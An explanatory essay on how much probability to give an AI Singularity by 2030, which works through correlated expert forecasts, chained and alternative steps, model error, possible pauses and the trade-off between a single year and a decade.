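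In 1998, Vernor Vinge replied to Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that the Singularity was both good and nearly inevitable. Vinge admitted that he badly wanted to agree, but warned that belief in a welcome and inevitable outcome has driven many of the most successful ideologies, whether or not their claims were true. He added that such a claim is sometimes true, and that people should compare their scenarios with events.

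Altman's forecasts fit Vinge's pattern well. Kokotajlo's do not, and wishful thinking is unlikely to explain them because he called himself "scared, sad, and angry" about them. Still, people can be drawn to believe in a frightening event if it makes their work seem more important, and those who already feared AI were more likely to start forecasting it.

Selection affects the surveys too. Researchers who doubt that AI will get far are less likely to enter the field, which should make the forecast dates too early. But Portfolio reports that the latest survey probably included too few people from the leading companies, because those companies now publish less. These people see the strongest models months before anyone else, so their absence probably makes the dates too late. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

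The best reason to listen to insiders is that they have private information. In November 2026, many forecasters got such information from one document, METR's heavily redacted report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues called the report their biggest single influence. Mother Jones also notes that the people raising the alarm belong to a small community, and that two of them, Christiano and METR's Ajeya Cotra, are married to each other.

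Agreement among such people is weak evidence. Suppose n forecasters are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Their average is then only as accurate as the average of this many independent forecasters:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between forecasters is 0.8, five of them provide as much information as 1.19 independent forecasters, and fifteen provide as much as 1.23. Even in a large survey, a correlation of only 0.2 means that 1,580 researchers provide about as much information as five independent ones.

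New data from other sources would therefore help more than new forecasters who have read the same report. For example, according to Mother Jones, OpenAI released figures on a measure similar to METR's two weeks after METR's report, and they showed only a small increase in how fast OpenAI's models were improving.

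## How much probability a fixed window can bear

A forecaster estimating the probability of a Singularity in 2027–2030 has to combine several kinds of uncertainty. Some developments must all happen, while any one of others would be enough. Her reasoning may also be wrong, and people may decide to slow AI down. Each factor changes the estimate by a simple rule, and together they can reduce it from 90% to less than 50%.

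### Steps that must all succeed

Suppose that a Singularity by the end of 2030 requires five things. AI has to learn which research is worth doing, companies need enough chips, the returns on AI research have to stay high, nothing can interrupt the work for long, and the resulting AI has to speed up technology outside software. A forecaster gives each of these an 80% chance. If they are independent, the chance of all five is

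0.8⁵ = 33%

If the five steps either all succeed or all fail, the chance that all succeed is 80%. If no two steps ever fail together, that chance is zero, because the five 20% chances of failure add up to 100%. Without knowing how the steps are connected, she can't narrow the range further.

The steps probably share some causes. Say that AI research is equally likely to turn out easy or hard, and that each step has a 95% chance in the easy case and a 65% chance in the hard one. Each still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of all five is now

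0.5 × 0.95⁵ + 0.5 × 0.65⁵ = 44%

Forecasters usually allow for shared causes by estimating the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have succeeded, then multiplying those probabilities. To get 90% from five steps, a forecaster would need to give each one about 98%.

### Ten steps to 0.4%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, applied this method to ten steps. They forecast AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. That includes physical work, so in this respect it is harder to achieve than a superintelligence that exists only as software.

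| Step, by 2043 | Their probability | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Invent the algorithms | 60% | Much closer, but people dispute how close |
| Find a way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% | Achieved for many tasks that a program can check |
| Run AI for under $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | Achieved for many tasks that AI can do |
| Invent cheap, good robots and make them in large numbers | 60% | Not achieved |
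| Greatly expand production of chips and power | 46% | Under way |
| Avoid derailment by regulation | 70% | No derailment so far |
| Avoid derailment by delays that AI itself causes | 90% | No derailment so far |
| Avoid derailment by war | 70% | No derailment so far |
| Avoid derailment by a pandemic | 90% | No derailment so far |
| Avoid derailment by a severe depression | 95% | No derailment so far |

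The product is 0.4%.

Much of their pessimism about learning and cost is now out of date. They doubted that AI could learn quickly outside games, where a computer can simulate the world and keep score. Developers have since trained models on huge numbers of mathematics and programming problems in parallel, with programs checking the answers. Nobody has done the same for teaching children to swim, an example one of the two gave in reply to a critic. They also thought hardware and software together would have to become at least 100,000 times more efficient before AI could work for $25 an hour. But in METR's 2025 study of time horizons, more than 80% of the successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have charged.

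Someone who counts the algorithms, the learning and the cost as achieved should divide 0.4% by 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.16, which gives 10%. This is generous, since all three are only partly achieved. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that getting above 10% seemed to require unreasonably high probabilities, and three and a half years of progress since then have raised the estimate much of the way from 0.4% to 10%.

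A Singularity that begins in software may not need cheap robots, and leaving them out raises the figure to 17%. The five possible derailments are then the largest obstacle, because even with all the technology in place, the chance of avoiding all five over twenty years is only 38%. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of avoiding them for any four years is 0.38^(4/20), or 82%. The risk is therefore lower the sooner the technology arrives, because a derailment such as a war can only prevent a Singularity that hasn't happened yet.

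### Do long chains push the answer too low?

Yudkowsky named this problem the "multiple-stage fallacy". *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* explains how it works. People accept a moderate probability for each step because it seems reasonable, but slight underestimates at every step multiply into a large underestimate at the end. If ten steps each have a 95% chance, all ten succeed about 60% of the time. A forecaster who gives each step 85% will get about 20%.

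A critic of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also objected that they had treated alternatives as requirements. The sum of five random quantities is above its average about half the time, even though all five are above their own averages only one time in 32. Similarly, very efficient algorithms could make up for expensive chips. The critic later conceded that the cost estimate did allow for algorithms better than the brain's.

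One of the two forecasters replied that they had used conditional probabilities, which already account for connections between steps. That is a good answer if the conditional probabilities are right, but they are hard to estimate. He also accepted that the learning step was "heavily entangled" with the date when the algorithms arrive. AI companies would have fifteen years to train AI on everything else if they found the algorithms in 2028, but only two if they found them in 2041. The single figure of 40% averages over these cases.

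Christiano thought the bigger disagreement was about automated research, which he expected to bring AGI much closer. An AI that can do research but can't teach swimming could still help people design better robots and chips. That would make most of the later steps more likely at the same time.

A commenter on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* defended multiplying long chains of probabilities, and said it was "very premature" to call this a fallacy on the basis of two examples. One was Nate Silver's 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Silver reached by giving him even odds at each of six stages. The other was the commenter's own estimate for cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later), which nobody can check yet.

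The commenter is right that this is weak evidence, and multiplication itself isn't a mistake. But a forecaster should learn from the steps that succeed. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave only a 4% chance that the algorithms, the learning and the low cost would all arrive by 2043. Anyone who started with their estimates should now have more trust in people who expected faster progress, including on the remaining steps.

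### Alternative routes

Alternatives raise the total. Suppose each of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence (computers, networks, human–machine links and biology) had a 20% chance of success within some period. If they were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − 0.8⁴ = 59%

But Vinge wrote that every route except biology depends largely on better computer hardware. Suppose there is a 50% chance that hardware improves enough and that, if it does, computers, networks and human–machine links each have a 40% chance of succeeding. Every route still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 51%.

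Routes other than AI add very little probability for 2027–2030. In 1993 Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably a much easier route than pure AI, and that the internet might lead to a Singularity before anything else. AI has since advanced much further than the other routes. Biology is especially slow, because a child born with an improved brain in 2027 would be three years old in 2030. A forecaster who gives AI 40% and each of the others 1% gets 42% overall.

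Different routes within AI matter more. Research judgment might come from more practice on tasks that a program can check, from a new kind of network, or from many AIs correcting each other's work. These routes all need money and chips, so they aren't independent. If two of them each had a 50% chance, the chance that at least one works would be lower than the 75% it would be if they were independent.

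Listing many routes can make the total probability too high, just as listing many steps can make it too low. Ten independent routes at 5% each give a total of 40%, and readers may not question the 5% because it sounds small. A forecaster can guard against this by asking how likely each route would still be if all the others had failed.

### Model error

A forecast also has to allow for mistakes in the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a calculated probability applies only if the calculation is sound. The probability of an event X is really

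P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | unsound) × P(unsound)

Ord and colleagues were writing about tiny risks, such as the chance that a particle collider destroys the Earth. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall probability is then about one in a million, a thousand times higher than the report's figure. They noted that the same reasoning lowers extremely high probabilities, but changes moderate ones little if the argument is probably sound.

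Models of AI progress are much less reliable than particle physics. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2030. A forecaster trusts it at 70%, and would give 30% if she had to do without it. Her probability is

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 72%

Even if the model gave a probability of 100%, hers could be no higher than 79%. To reach 90% with a model that gives 95%, she would have to be 92% confident in the model.

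To decide how far to trust a model, Ord and colleagues separate its theory, the particular model built on that theory, and the calculations. If a forecaster gives these a 90%, 80% and 97% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is about 70%. Calculation errors are common even in careful work. They cite a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results were wrong, and audits that found errors in roughly 88% of spreadsheets.

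Brendan Halstead made this kind of adjustment in August 2026. Lifland and colleagues report that the group's new model gave him a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. He chose the new figures by judgment, but he would have got the same result by giving the model's figures 75% of the weight and fallback estimates of 30% and 50% the other 25%.

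The fallback probability matters as much as the trust in the model. A fallback of 5%, close to what Laplace's rule gives for four years, lowers the forecaster's 72% to 64.5%, while a fallback of 60% raises it to 81%. An unsound model can also predict progress that is too slow, as the AI Futures Project found when progress beat its most aggressive forecast, so an error in the model doesn't always mean a later date.

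A second argument helps if it could be right when the first is wrong. Suppose she has two independent models, gives each a 70% chance of being sound, and would put the probability at 90% if either were sound. There is a 9% chance that both are unsound, so her probability rises to 85%. Two models that rely on the same report from Anthropic would raise it much less.

### If people slow AI down

A forecast that assumes no pause describes only what would happen without one. Lifland and colleagues admitted in August that they had been unclear about whether their forecasts made this assumption, and that some of them had ignored possible slowdowns while their published notes implied the opposite. They decided to forecast what would happen if AI progressed as fast as technically possible. In November they called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If people took that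 advice, their dates would probably be too early.

Say our forecaster's 72% assumes no pause, there is a 25% chance of one, and a pause would cut the probability to 10%. Her overall figure is

0.75 × 0.72 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 56.5%

The probability should probably be lower, because people are more likely to pause if AI is advancing fast. Suppose instead that they pause only in futures where AI is on course to automate research by 2030, and do so in 35% of those. The chance of a pause is still 25%. If every pause lasts past 2030, the probability that AI automates research by then is 0.72 × 0.65, or 47%.

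Vinge argued that a ban would fail because automation gives such an advantage in business and war that any country that forbids it merely ensures that someone else gets it first. But even if nobody can prevent a Singularity, people might delay one, and a five-year delay would be enough to make a forecast for 2030 wrong.

*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a summary of an interview, lists fourteen common mistakes, including forecasting what "could" happen instead of what "will". Ord, first author of *Probing the Improbable*, thinks agreement is more feasible than Vinge did. He argues that the danger will become more visible as AI improves, and that the United States and China could then verify a deal. During the Cold War, the superpowers proved they had given up bombers by sawing them in half where spy planes could see them. He also points out that almost no scientists try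 to clone humans, mainly because they think it would be wrong.

These are good reasons to take the possibility of a pause seriously, but they don't show that one will begin in time. The major nuclear treaties took years to negotiate, and a slow negotiation would have little effect on 2027. A cautious forecaster can reasonably choose a figure above or below 25%.

A Superhuman AI Researcher is also not yet a Singularity. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that one follows by the end of 2030, her figures become:

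| Allowance made | Probability |
|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher by 2030, according to the model | 90% |
| After model error | 72% |
| After a possible pause | 56.5% |
| After the chance that no Singularity follows in time | 40% |

This is also a chain of steps, so she has to check that she hasn't counted anything twice. For example, if she chose the 30% fallback with possible pauses in mind, she has already allowed for part of that delay.

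Some people have expressed far more confidence. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, also by Ord, quotes Dario Amodei's 2025 prediction that AI comparable to a nation of highly intelligent people would arrive "almost certainly no later than 2030". If "almost certainly" means 95%, and a pause would cut the chance of arrival by 2030 to 10%, he could allow at most a 5.6% chance of a pause, even if he were certain that the AI would arrive by then without one.

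### The case for a high probability by 2030

Progress no longer has to speed up for AI research to be automated before 2030. Lifland and colleagues' simplest extrapolations leave out any further help from better AI, yet they put the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Even if the wait until mid-2028 doubled, the milestone would arrive around March 2030.

Help from better AI could make progress even faster. Lifland and colleagues cite a simple model by Tom Davidson, who made the 2021 base-rate estimate. In that model, superintelligence arrives in about a year if better software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion. The mathematical results of 2026 add to the case, since AI did in months what most forecasters expected to take decades. AI companies also have several possible ways to supply whatever is still missing.

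This is a strong case for automated AI research by 2030. It is a weaker case for a Singularity by then, because an automated researcher that arrived in March 2030 would leave only nine months for everything else a Singularity requires. The case also relies heavily on trends at one company and on judgment improving about as steadily as measured skills.

### The case against

Ord gives several reasons to expect a longer wait. AI has often passed what looked like the last important test, only to turn out to lack another ability, and nobody knows how many more are missing. Companies have increased computing power partly by spending more and redirecting existing chip production to AI, and neither can continue indefinitely. AI has also improved fastest on tasks where a program can check the answer, whereas learning to run a café by the same method might require running 100,000 unprofitable ones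 first.

He doubts that AI research consists mainly of work that programs can check. Researchers must sometimes find a new way of thinking about a whole problem, and he had not seen AI do that. He gave the interview on July 2, 2026, before METR's assessment and the wave of mathematical proofs. Those results weaken his case about AI's ability to solve problems, but they are less relevant to its ability to choose which problems to solve.

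Ord also compares a new superintelligence to an exceptionally bright graduate who still lacks experience, contacts and trust. He thinks it could need six months to twenty years to reach senior-level competence, depending on the job. Many copies could pool what they learn, but they can't gain experience of events that haven't happened yet. This is a better objection to predictions of rapid change across the economy than to predictions of AI improving AI.

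The two cases therefore conflict less than they seem to from the headlines. A forecaster could accept most of both, give automated AI research a good chance of arriving by 2030, and still think a transformation of technology in general will probably take longer. The strongest reason not to be highly confident of such a Singularity by 2030 is that the research, the returns, the physical work and the politics all have to go well within four years.

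### Does ignorance favor late dates?

Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* argues that something as momentous as a Singularity is somewhat likely this century, even before we look at the details of AI. It says that demanding especially good arguments for such an extraordinary event is a reasonable first reaction, but ultimately rejects the demand. This argument answers people who assume a Singularity is far away because we don't know when it will happen, or who think nothing so dramatic can happen in our lifetimes, but it doesn't support any particular decade.

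The result depends on how a forecaster represents ignorance. Suppose she is sure only that the wait is between one year and a hundred. If she spreads her probability evenly over the years, the next four get about 3%. But she might think that a wait of one to ten years is as likely as a wait of ten to a hundred. The chance of an event within four years is then

ln(4) / ln(100) = 30%

Neither method is neutral, and neither gives a probability close to 90%. Ignorance is therefore a reason not to be nearly certain either that a Singularity will happen by 2030 or that it won't. Someone who gives it a 0.1% chance is claiming to know a great deal about what AI can't do.

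Ord's own forecast is wide. His median date for AI that could take over the world, and that at least doubles the rate of scientific progress, is 2038, and his 80% range runs from about three to a hundred years away. He still gives it a one in five chance of arriving within five years, which is too high for planners to ignore. He warns that uncertainty doesn't justify picking the most convenient date.

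### A year or a decade

Early in 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast for a Top-Expert-Dominating AI was also wide. Forethought divides it by American presidential terms:

| Period | Kokotajlo's probability |
|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% |
| The term after that, to January 2037 | 13% |
| Later or never | 24% |

He gave a 76% probability to the eleven years to January 2037, but no more than 35% to any single four-year term. Someone could therefore be fairly confident about the whole period without being confident about any one term.

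In general, a forecaster needs much less knowledge to be confident about a decade than about a shorter period. If an event has a constant 21% chance of happening each year, as long as it hasn't happened yet, it has a 90% chance of happening within ten years but only a 61% chance within four. To assign a 90% probability to one particular year, a forecaster must know nearly all the remaining steps and how long each will take.

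Forecasts for single years are also less stable. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's site, Kokotajlo's August forecast gave a Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 23% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and by November everyone in the group gave it at least 35%. Mowshowitz notes in thezvi that when growth is exponential, small changes in its acceleration can change the date dramatically. An error of two years can ruin a forecast for 2028 but hardly affect one for the decade.

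Deliberate delay has a similar effect. A two-year pause that began in January 2027 would use up half of the four years from 2027 through 2030, but only a fifth of the decade from 2027 through 2036.
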